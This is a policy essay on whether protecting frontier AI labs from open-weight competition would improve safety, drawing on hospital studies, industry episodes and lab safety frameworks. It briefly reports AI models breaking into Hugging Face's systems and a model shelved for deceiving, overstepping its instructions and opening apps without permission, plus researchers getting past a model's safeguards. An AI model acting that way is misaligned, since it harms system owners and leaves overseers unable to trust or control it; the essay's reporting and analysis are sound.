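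The government also rated the English hospitals every year on quality, access and finances, and sometimes replaced the managers of those that did badly. Researchers could count deaths because heart attacks are common and hospitals record what happens to the patients.

Frontier AI labs face little outside oversight, and their safety is hard to measure. The White House's testing framework is voluntary, and American inspectors can't routinely enter a lab and stop it from using a dangerous model. The labs were slow to notice their own models' break-ins in 2026. Researchers can't count AI catastrophes the way they count heart-attack deaths, because a lab could take large risks for years without causing one.

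This reply seriously weakens the claim that open-weight competition would keep labs safe. Without an inspector, a lab that skips tests for rare dangers may lose nothing, even if its customers can leave at any time. But the reply doesn't show that protection would make labs safer, because a protected lab would have no inspector either. Much of the evidence for protection also comes from regulated industries such as banking, where a bank loses all its future profit if a regulator closes it.

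### Sheltered from followers but not from equals

Most arguments about complacency concern a monopolist, but a ban on open-weight models would leave at least three strong labs competing with one another. The hospital studies give a rough idea of how much competition such a ban would remove. Suppose three labs each had 30 per cent of the market and an open-weight supplier had the other 10 per cent. By the concentration index, that market is as competitive as one with 3.6 equal firms, and a ban would reduce that number to three.

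If these firms were English hospitals, Cooper and colleagues' estimate would imply that death rates fell about 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly after the ban, a quarter of the effect of going from four equal hospitals to two. The calculation can't predict AI accidents, but it suggests that removing a small follower would matter much less than merging two leading labs. It may understate the follower's importance, because a free model can force labs to cut prices even if few customers switch to it.

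The kind of competition that remained could matter more than the amount. Open-weight models compete largely on price, while the leading closed labs also compete to have the best model. Shielding the labs might therefore weaken competition on price more than on quality. That would make the AI market more like the English hospital market of 2006, in which hospitals couldn't undercut one another and had to compete on quality.

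Suppose the same formula applied to an AI lab instead of the hospital in the table. With open-weight competition, customers respond strongly to both price and quality, with p at 8 and q at 2. The lab charges $9,600 per customer and spends $2,400 of that on quality. If a ban lowers p to 6 but leaves q at 2, the lab can raise its price to $12,000, and it increases quality spending to $4,000. But if the ban also lowers q below about 1.4, because unhappy customers have fewer places to go, the lab spends less on quality than it did before the ban.

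Protection from followers could therefore improve visible safety if the leading labs kept competing hard for each other's customers. But three firms can reach an unspoken understanding not to compete hard more easily than a larger group can. Each might realise that the others would simply match any price cut or expensive new safeguard. An open-weight rival makes such an understanding harder to maintain because it gives customers an alternative. If a ban removed that rival and the labs stopped competing hard, the quiet life that Hicks described could develop even without a monopoly.

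## What frontier labs did after major open-weight releases

Open-weight developers have shaken the leading closed labs twice, when DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 and when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both times the labs soon offered cheaper models, but their safety work moved in opposite directions. In the months after R1, testers of OpenAI's models complained that they had too little time. In the months after K3, OpenAI held models back for extra tests and Anthropic postponed training its next model.

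### DeepSeek R1 and the promise of faster releases

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, R1 worked through problems step by step before answering, and it performed about as well for much less money. A week later, as technology shares fell, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on X. He pledged that OpenAI would "deliver much better models", according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'* quotes the rest of the post, in which he called it "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and added, "we will pull up some releases".

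Altman was promising to move faster because of an open-weight model, R1, as supporters of protection would predict, but it is hard to find a release that OpenAI clearly brought forward. OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January, but Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that it was finished and would be available in about two weeks. In February he said that OpenAI would build the larger o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. He reversed that decision in April, so customers got o3 sooner than under the February plan but had to wait longer for GPT-5. He said that combining the systems was harder than expected and that GPT-5 could be much better than first planned.

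OpenAI charged 63 per cent less per token for o3-mini than for its predecessor, o1-mini. R1 may have influenced the price, since companies can change prices much faster than models. OpenAI presented the lower price as part of a long decline in its prices since GPT-4.

Labs published some safety documents late that spring and others not at all. OpenAI launched its "deep research" tool in early February and published the safety report more than three weeks later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and documented it in April, explaining that the first version was experimental. OpenAI published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. Neither company cited competition as a reason, though a lab that was rushing would be unlikely to say so.

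### Shorter safety tests

On 11 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Its sources were eight people familiar with the tests. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, adds that they also described less thorough work and fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

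OpenAI disputed that less time meant worse tests. The Decoder reported that Johannes Heidecke, who then led the company's preparations for severe risks, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance". When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's newly revised safety framework. Automation can speed up a fixed set of tests, but it is less likely to replace the open-ended probing that found problems in GPT-4 after two months.

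Reports differ on which competitors led OpenAI to shorten its safety tests. City AM names Google, Meta and xAI, of which only Meta was then mainly an open-weight developer. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) singles out open-weight rivals such as DeepSeek. The timing suggests DeepSeek was not the main cause. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week in May 2024, eight months before DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI had almost no close competitor when it tested GPT-4, but by May 2024 Google and Anthropic had both released models of similar ability. The shorter tests are therefore better evidence of harm to safety from competition among closed labs than from open-weight competition, although R1 may have made an existing problem worse.

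### The tests for gpt-oss

R1 had a clearer effect on OpenAI's attitude to publishing weights. Eleven days after R1's release, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. In March 2025, the company announced that it would publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. It released the model, gpt-oss, that August.

OpenAI couldn't rely on its usual filters for a model that anyone could download and modify, so it tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it used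 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model had to break into practice systems.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" level of dangerous capability. OpenAI reported in the model's safety documentation that its internal safety advisers had reviewed the work and agreed that the modified model didn't reach High in either field. The company also asked outsiders to examine its method. One of them, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, stressed that it had not judged whether OpenAI should release the weights.

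Altman postponed the release in July 2025 to allow more tests, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". He did so just as Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open model, so competition from open weights didn't prevent the delay.

An open-weight competitor therefore probably raised OpenAI's safety spending by encouraging it to release a model that needed unusual tests. But those tests dealt with a danger that OpenAI created by publishing the weights. If the company had kept all its models closed, it would have spent less on this work and the danger wouldn't have existed, so the increase in spending is a poor sign of progress.

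OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It found that an existing open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss on most tests. This comparison is reasonable for estimating how much harm one release adds, but it also makes each new release easier to justify after another capable open model has come out.

### Prices after Kimi K3

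When K3 appeared in July 2026, companies were already complaining about the cost of AI. According to Forlini's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026), customers had criticised Anthropic's Fable 5 for using so many tokens that it exhausted their budgets. In the weeks after K3's release, all three leading labs made their models cheaper to use or dropped plans to charge more.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Change |
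| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 July | Anthropic | Launched Opus 5, with nearly the ability of Fable 5 at half its price |
| 30 July | OpenAI | Cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% |
| 13 August | Google | Launched Gemini 3.7 Flash at half its predecessor's price until January 2027 |
| 21 August | OpenAI | Cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol by 20% for input and 33% for output, for three months |
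| August | Anthropic | Cancelled a 50% price rise for Sonnet 5 planned for 1 September |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Kept Fable 5.1 at Fable 5's base price but cut the charge for reusing processed text by 75% |

OpenAI attributed the July price cuts to efficiency. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the Sol model helped reduce the cost of serving customers by 20 per cent and make text generation over 15 per cent more efficient. If both gains applied fully to Luna and didn't overlap, they would have lowered its cost by about 30 per cent. The rest of Luna's 80 per cent price cut must have come from other savings or a lower profit margin.

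The timing also suggests competitive pressure. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points out that price cuts often come months after a launch, but these came after three weeks. OpenAI made by far the largest cut to the price of Luna, its cheapest model, and at first left the price of Sol, its best, unchanged. This pattern would be expected if open-weight models were competing mainly for customers who don't need the best model. But Google and Microsoft were also offering cheap closed models. ifeng's *OpenAI大幅降低两款GPT-5.6模型价格* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report, lists them alongside Chinese start-ups as the competitors OpenAI was trying to hold off.

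The same article has the most direct evidence that K3 mattered to a closed lab. When Google launched Gemini 3.6 Flash in July, it advertised that the model cost less per task than K3 and other Chinese models, which suggests Google thought its customers were making the same comparison.

Anthropic said it kept Sonnet 5's launch price because businesses that had built products on the model needed predictable costs, according to Huxiu's *中国AI涨价美国降价* (2026). Huxiu adds that most commentators instead credited competition from Chinese models and among American ones. The price gap between Chinese and American models was also narrowing because Moonshot charged more than three and a half times as much for K3's output as for its predecessor's.

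A change to Anthropic's subscriptions shows how hard it is to separate the effects of open and closed competition. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions because it was short of computing power, but two days after Kimi K3's launch it announced that its more expensive plans would keep the model. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) credited the reversal to GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, and only "maybe to a lesser extent" to Kimi. Willison also wondered whether Anthropic would have to scale back training to serve these customers. If so, competition for customers would have slowed development by taking chips away from training.

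### Safeguards and testing after Kimi K3

Anthropic launched Opus 5 eight days after K3's release, so K3 can't have prompted its development, though it could have affected the launch date. Opus 5 had looser restrictions than Fable 5. Anthropic estimated in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that the new model's cybersecurity filters would intervene about 85 per cent less often than Fable 5's.

Customers had been asking for this change, and Forlini reports complaints that Fable 5's strict guardrails hindered ordinary coding and security work. The change therefore fits the prediction that a lab facing competition will refuse fewer requests. But Anthropic also had a technical reason for it, because Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable cybersecurity model, at finding weaknesses in software but much worse at turning them into attacks. Although Opus 5's restrictions were looser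 than Fable 5's, they were stricter on some cybersecurity tasks than those of Opus 4.8, the model it replaced, so it isn't clear that Anthropic's overall caution fell.

OpenAI became more cautious in the same weeks, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had stopped training new models for two weeks, isolated its test environments more thoroughly and monitored its AI agents more closely.

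On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. This may have been the first time a frontier lab publicly slowed a model because of its cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

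On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the company's Critical threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. Astra launched two days later (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson told Fortune that the pause and extra tests had delayed the release by "a certain number of weeks".

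According to OpenAI's safety overview for the model, the company also began monitoring everything its agents did, including their written reasoning, and required a model to pass an alignment test before employees could use it. OpenAI made these changes while K3 was available for anyone to download, but it cited the break-in and the model's capabilities as its reasons.

Anthropic did not pause, although its own models had broken into outside systems during tests and K3 competed with its products too. In mid-August it maintained, in a 186-page report, that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip" because Anthropic had usually been more cautious than OpenAI in public. Since both companies faced competition from K3, its release can't explain why only OpenAI paused. The difference more likely came from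 what each company had found in its own models and how much it trusted its safeguards.

Employees may also have influenced OpenAI. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Heidecke. Andrew Freedman of the safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a lab competing for them has a commercial reason to take safety seriously even if its customers don't ask for it.

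### The delays of autumn 2026

OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6 Sol and Luna later in September and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it had shelved that model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help.

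The decision weakened OpenAI's competitive position. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), Moonshot's model overtook GPT-6 Astra on an index of overall ability in late October. OpenAI didn't launch a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, until November.

But by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up only the income from an upgrade, not all its income from a new generation of models, because GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale less than four weeks earlier. The faults would also have been obvious to customers. A business that asks an AI agent to update a spreadsheet will notice if the agent opens other applications without permission. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to fix this fault that it would not have had for a flaw that harmed only outsiders.

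Anthropic's delay is harder to attribute to customer demand. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused public releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make AI more capable.

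The AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. Anthropic was continuing its smaller-scale research and other labs were still training models, which helps explain why the effect would be so small. The estimate comes from a model and depends on its assumptions. It also measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive, so it leaves out any benefit from safer training or better security at Anthropic.

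Anthropic had signalled in early September that it might go further. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), it wrote that senior leaders and many employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions by individual companies.

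OpenAI made a similar case for common rules. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it wrote that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models had hurt it competitively, and argued that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. This supports the theory that racing puts cautious labs at a disadvantage. But Anthropic and Google were the rivals most likely to benefit from a pause at OpenAI, and a ban on open-weight models wouldn't affect them. OpenAI also has an interest in saying that its restraint hurt it competitively, because that makes it look more responsible.

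### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Several labs have written clauses about competition into their safety policies. Under these clauses, an open-weight release could allow a lab to weaken its safeguards even if the lab lost no customers to it.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* about other developers' releases. If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote in its announcement, "we may adjust our requirements". Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model at the Critical level must have safeguards even during development. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

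The company set itself four conditions for making an adjustment. It must rigorously confirm that the rival system has changed the level of risk, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve little once criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose 100 criminals can already get help with cyberattacks from an open-weight model. If OpenAI loosened its filters and 50 of them switched to its model, the number of attacks might hardly change. But if OpenAI's model were more capable or easier to use, the same people could do more damage, and others might join them. The clause is therefore reasonable only when the rival's model is about as capable and easy to use as OpenAI's.

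Kimi K3 might have met the first part of the test. OpenAI first treated one of its models as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and the British and American assessment in July put K3 about six months behind the best American models. K3 was therefore probably near the High level. Users can cheaply strip an open-weight model's safeguards, so almost any filter OpenAI kept would be "more protective" than none. The condition about overall risk would restrain OpenAI most.

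But K3 gave OpenAI no grounds to relax its safeguards for Astra, because no open-weight model was known to have reached the Critical level. As long as open-weight models trail the leaders, they can trigger the clause only for capabilities the leaders have had for some time, so it puts the safeguards on older and cheaper models at more risk than those on the newest ones. A ban on selling Chinese models to American businesses wouldn't remove that risk, since criminals could still download the weights.

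Anthropic's policy once had a similar escape clause. If a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that it would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge that risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and softened its promise to pause development when it couldn't make a model safe enough. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it would delay development to contain a catastrophic risk if it believed it had a significant lead, but it doesn't promise to do so when competitors are close. Protection from open-weight models wouldn't bring that promise into force while OpenAI and Google are at about the same level, because Anthropic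 still wouldn't be well ahead. Anthropic's delay in November is notable partly because the company had no such lead.

Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* makes a looser reservation. It says that some precautions protect society only if all the relevant companies take them, and that Google's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others "across the field adopt similar protocols". One open-weight release wouldn't obviously be enough to trigger that reservation, but it would weaken the case for some precautions more than others. Guarding a model's weights against theft does little for public safety once anyone can download an equally capable model, but checking whether the company's own model deceives people remains just as useful.

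Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* reserves the highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If an open-weight model already made the same attack possible, a new Meta model wouldn't uniquely enable it and could fall below that level. An open-weight release is therefore more directly relevant under Meta's policy than under OpenAI's, because Meta wouldn't need to declare an exception.

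No lab has publicly announced that it weakened its safeguards under one of these clauses. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI hasn't done so, because it promised to make any such adjustment public. It is weaker evidence about Google and Meta, which could take competitors into account in an ordinary risk assessment. The clearest case of a lab retreating from a safety commitment came in February 2026, five months before K3, when Anthropic revised its policy instead of invoking an exception.

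OpenAI's clause may not last in its current form. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the framework because many of the dangers it described had been theoretical when OpenAI drafted most of it in 2023. OpenAI also now has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its obligations under the European Union's AI Act. A competitor's conduct doesn't excuse a company from following the law, even if the company's voluntary policy makes allowances for it.

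### Which explanation each event favours

No government protected any of these labs from open-weight models, so there is no protected lab to compare them with. Closed rivals, break-ins and government orders were changing the labs' behaviour at the same time. Still, each explanation fits some events better than others.

| Event | Other possible causes | Explanation it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
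| Altman's promise to bring releases forward, January 2025 | Wish to reassure investors | Open-weight competition speeds labs up |
| Shorter tests at OpenAI, reported April 2025 | Automation | Racing reduces safety work, mainly among closed labs |
| Extra tests for gpt-oss, summer 2025 | Concern for reputation | A new kind of release needs new safety work |
| Price cuts, July and August 2026 | Lower costs, closed rivals | Open-weight models compete for customers, with no clear effect on safety |
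| OpenAI's training pause and Astra's delay, summer 2026 | Staff departures | Accidents and dangerous capabilities lead to more safety work |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Political attention after the break-in | Labs fix faults that customers would notice |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Public concern, its coming share sale | Managers' own fear of a catastrophe |

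The delays of 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that labs can't show restraint while they face open-weight competition. Both companies held back when the best open models were closer to the frontier than they had been for most of the previous year. But the delays are much weaker evidence that competition doesn't reduce restraint, since OpenAI might have paused for two months instead of two weeks if it had been protected. Freedman told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend partly on "market pressures".

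Government action produced the fastest change. In June 2026 the United States imposed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported that they could get around its safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the model on 12 June and rereleased it on 30 June with stronger security, as Forlini describes. No change in safety work after R1 or K3 followed as directly from its cause. The episode also makes it harder to compare Anthropic's behaviour before and after K3's launch, because the company had strengthened its safeguards only two weeks earlier.

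Release dates are also hard to interpret. Opus 5 was Anthropic's fourth model in less than two months, but the other three came out in June, before K3. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, a week before K3, and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, despite its pause. The labs were already releasing models so quickly that even a large effect of K3 on their pace would be hard to detect.

A better test may be possible within a single company. K3 competed more directly with OpenAI's cheaper models, Luna and Terra, than with its best one, Sol, while the Hugging Face break-in and the arguments in Washington affected the whole company. If open-weight competition reduces safety work, OpenAI should have cut testing time for Luna and Terra relative to Sol after July 2026. OpenAI said it matched each GPT-5.6 model's safeguards to its capabilities, so researchers would have to compare each model with its own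 predecessor, but OpenAI doesn't publish the testing figures needed to do that.

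## How the form of protection changes its effect on safety

Governments could protect frontier labs from open-weight models in several ways. These differ in whom they exclude, how much profit they create and what the labs have to do in return.

| Measure | Whom it excludes | Extra profit for frontier labs | What the labs must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on Chinese open-weight models | Chinese developers, from American customers | Higher prices, mainly for cheaper models | Nothing |
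| One pre-release safety standard for all models | Developers whose models fail or who can't afford the tests | Little, unless many open-weight models fail | Pass the same tests |
| Enforcement against distillation | Developers who rely on copying | A longer period of premium prices for each new model | Detect and report copying |
| Liability for developers | Mainly developers who can't control how others use their models | Little, and a large loss after an accident | Pay for the harm they cause |

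### What a ban on Chinese models can't reach

A ban would require nothing of labs in return, so safety would improve only if they chose to spend some of the extra profit on it. That profit would be limited, because American law can stop a bank in Ohio from running Kimi K3.1 Pro but not a bank in Brazil. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that people around the world will adopt the best models wherever they come from, unless trade barriers intervene. If open-weight competition cost a lab $10 billion of profit a year, $4 billion of it in the United States, a ban could restore at most $4 billion, because the lab would still have to compete with open-weight prices abroad.

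Foreign development would continue too, since Moonshot would keep its chips, researchers and other customers. Restricting American open-weight models as well would do little to limit access, because foreign ones would remain available, as the Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* points out. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner predicts that countries seeking control over their own AI would then build on Chinese models.

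Much of the harm from a ban would fall on American users. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that start-ups and other businesses that have built on open models would suffer more than the frontier labs.

### One safety standard for every model

A common standard would exclude models based on how dangerous they are, regardless of origin or price. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that any good reason for the government to supervise safety controls on closed models applies to open ones too. Testers can measure what an open model does without its guardrails, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers the usual objection that testing the guardrails is pointless because users can remove them in minutes. Under such a test, an open-weight model with dangerous abilities would fail, while a closed model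 with the same abilities could pass if its filters worked.

Such a standard would protect frontier labs from only the most dangerous open-weight models, so the labs would still face most of the price competition. They would also have to do the tests themselves.

The cost of testing could still exclude harmless models. If tests cost $20 million per model, a lab with $10 billion of revenue would spend 0.2 per cent of its revenue on each model, but a developer with $100 million would spend 20 per cent. A government could avoid this by paying for the tests, but it would have more trouble enforcing the requirement on a company in Beijing that published untested weights.

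Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would report such a danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The threshold is so high that the government would exclude few open-weight models and would rarely stop a frontier lab either.

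The draft would let labs pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. But unless the government assigned evaluators to labs, an evaluator that hoped to assess a lab's next model would still have a reason to be lenient, as New York's garages did.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

A safety rule can make products less safe if it is weak and applies only to the companies that adapt a model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a model of two companies. A lab builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The government first announces minimum safety levels. The companies then agree how to divide the revenue. After that, the lab brings the product to safety level β0, and the specialist raises it to β1.

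In the simplest version, revenue is r times the final safety level, and the lab receives a share δ of it. Each company's costs grow with the square of the safety it adds:

lab's profit = δrβ1 − c0β0²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ1 − c1(β1 − β0)².

Suppose r is 2, both cost parameters are 1 and the companies always split the revenue equally. The table shows what each would do.

| Rule | Safety the lab adds | Safety the specialist adds | Final safety | Lab's profit | Specialist's profit |
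| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Minimum of 0.8 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Minimum of 0.6 for the lab and 1.2 for the specialist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

When only the specialist has to meet a safety minimum, the lab can stop working on safety, because the specialist must make up the difference. The lab loses 0.20 in revenue but saves 0.25 in costs. When both have to meet a suitable minimum, each can count on the other to do more, and both earn more than they would without a rule.

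In this example, a safety minimum for the specialist alone backfires only if it is between 0.75 and 1.0. Below 0.75, the lab earns more by continuing its safety work. Above 1.0, the law requires more safety than the companies would have provided without it. Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules can backfire in a wide range of cases, provided that without a rule the lab would invest something in safety and the specialist would make a profit. The effect doesn't appear in Tsoy's model of AI providers and their clients, so it depends on how the two companies share the work and the revenue.

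A law that made American hospitals check the open-weight models they used, but required nothing of the developers, would resemble the harmful case. The danger is smaller for catastrophic risks. In the economic model, customers pay more for a safer product, and the lab cuts back on safety work that this revenue had funded. If customers pay nothing for protection against catastrophe, a lab that cares only about profit does no work to prevent it, so a weak rule can't reduce that work.

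### Distillation and liability

Enforcement against distillation is narrower than a ban, because it leaves developers free to compete with their own research. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Meserole said American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and distillation had helped narrow the lead to four to six months. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI belong to the forum and would gain from enforcement, so his estimate isn't neutral.

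A longer follower lag would give labs more future profit to lose in an accident, but also more to gain from releasing the next model quickly. One method of enforcement would slow releases directly. Labs could at first limit powerful new models to trusted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This would delay copying and leave more time for tests. But a copier needs access to only one leading model, so the delay would work only if every lab with a comparable model did the same.

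Liability would give a lab more to lose without giving it more profit. In the worked example, a lab with $100 billion at stake spends $6.9 billion on safety. If an accident also cost it $50 billion in damages, it would spend $11.0 billion, as much as if protection had raised its future profit by half. Liability would also raise safety spending when customers had no alternative to switch to. With the same damages, the protected lab with only $75 billion at stake would spend $9.2 billion instead of $4.1 billion.

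But open-ended liability would fall hardest on American open-weight developers, who can't stop misuse of a model once its weights are public. If courts held developers responsible for everything strangers did with their models, many would stop publishing weights. Chinese developers could keep publishing theirs, because they would be largely out of reach of American courts. The law could avoid much of this by making developers pay only for harm they could have prevented, for example by running a standard test before release.

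### Releasing more American weights

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes increasing open-weight competition rather than shielding frontier labs from it. The labs want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats. A lab that used the exemption would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Many companies could then host the models and compete on price, which would push prices towards the cost of computing.

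This would add competition for ordinary customers while letting the labs cooperate on the most advanced models. The amount of added competition would depend on the release schedule. The best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the frontier, so an American model published nine months after its closed version would appeal mainly to customers who avoid Chinese models.

Requiring a lab to publish its weights in exchange for the exemption could reduce joint safety work. Publishing could cost the lab a lot of revenue, and a lab that considered the loss too great could refuse and go without the exemption. The public would then get neither the joint safety work nor the open models. If the joint work is valuable, a government has good reason to allow it without unrelated conditions.

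### Regulatory capture

Economists have long been suspicious of proposals like the labs'. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Established firms want governments to keep out newcomers and hold back substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine. They often succeed because a few firms gain enough to pay for lobbyists, while the costs are spread across so many customers that few notice them. For example, a rule that costs 100 million customers $10 a year each can be worth $1 billion a year to a handful of firms.

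Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, made this accusation in September 2026, after Amodei called for labs to be free to coordinate a slowdown. Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) called the request a ruse.

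But a rule can benefit established firms and still reduce harm. Stigler's own evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were stricter where trucks competed more closely with railways, which is consistent with capture, and where the roads were worse, which is consistent with a sincere wish to protect them. In the late 1980s, the chemical company DuPont supported international limits on ozone-destroying gases when it expected to profit from selling substitutes, and those limits did protect the ozone layer.

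A lab's commercial interest in a rule is therefore a reason to examine the rule closely, but not enough reason to reject it. One useful test is how much the rule would improve the labs' safety if it excluded no competitors. A testing standard would still make the labs test their models, even if every open-weight model passed. A ban on open-weight models would do nothing for the labs' safety in that case, because it places no other obligation on them.

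### Protection in return for safety work

Governments could also make protection conditional on safety work. American drug law has done this since 1997. A company can earn six more months of protection from generic copies by testing a drug in children. The Food and Drug Administration specifies the studies, and the company gets the extension whatever the results. The extension also covers sales to adults, so it can be worth far more than the children's market.

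Sinha and colleagues (2018) examined the 54 products that earned an extension between 2007 and 2012. Their makers ran 141 trials involving about 20,000 children. The trials led regulators to approve wider use of 29 products and new uses for three, and they produced new safety information for 16. The trials cost a median of $36.4 million per product. After subtracting that cost, companies gained a median of $176.0 million from the extra months, at the expense of patients and insurers who would otherwise have bought cheaper copies.

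The scheme shows that companies will do specific, checkable safety work in return for protection. But the reward depends on a drug's sales, not on the cost of the studies or how much children need them, so it can be larger than necessary and gives companies the strongest reason to study best-selling drugs. Since 2003 the government has also been able to require many paediatric studies without offering the extension. If it can require safety work from AI labs, it may not need to offer them protection.

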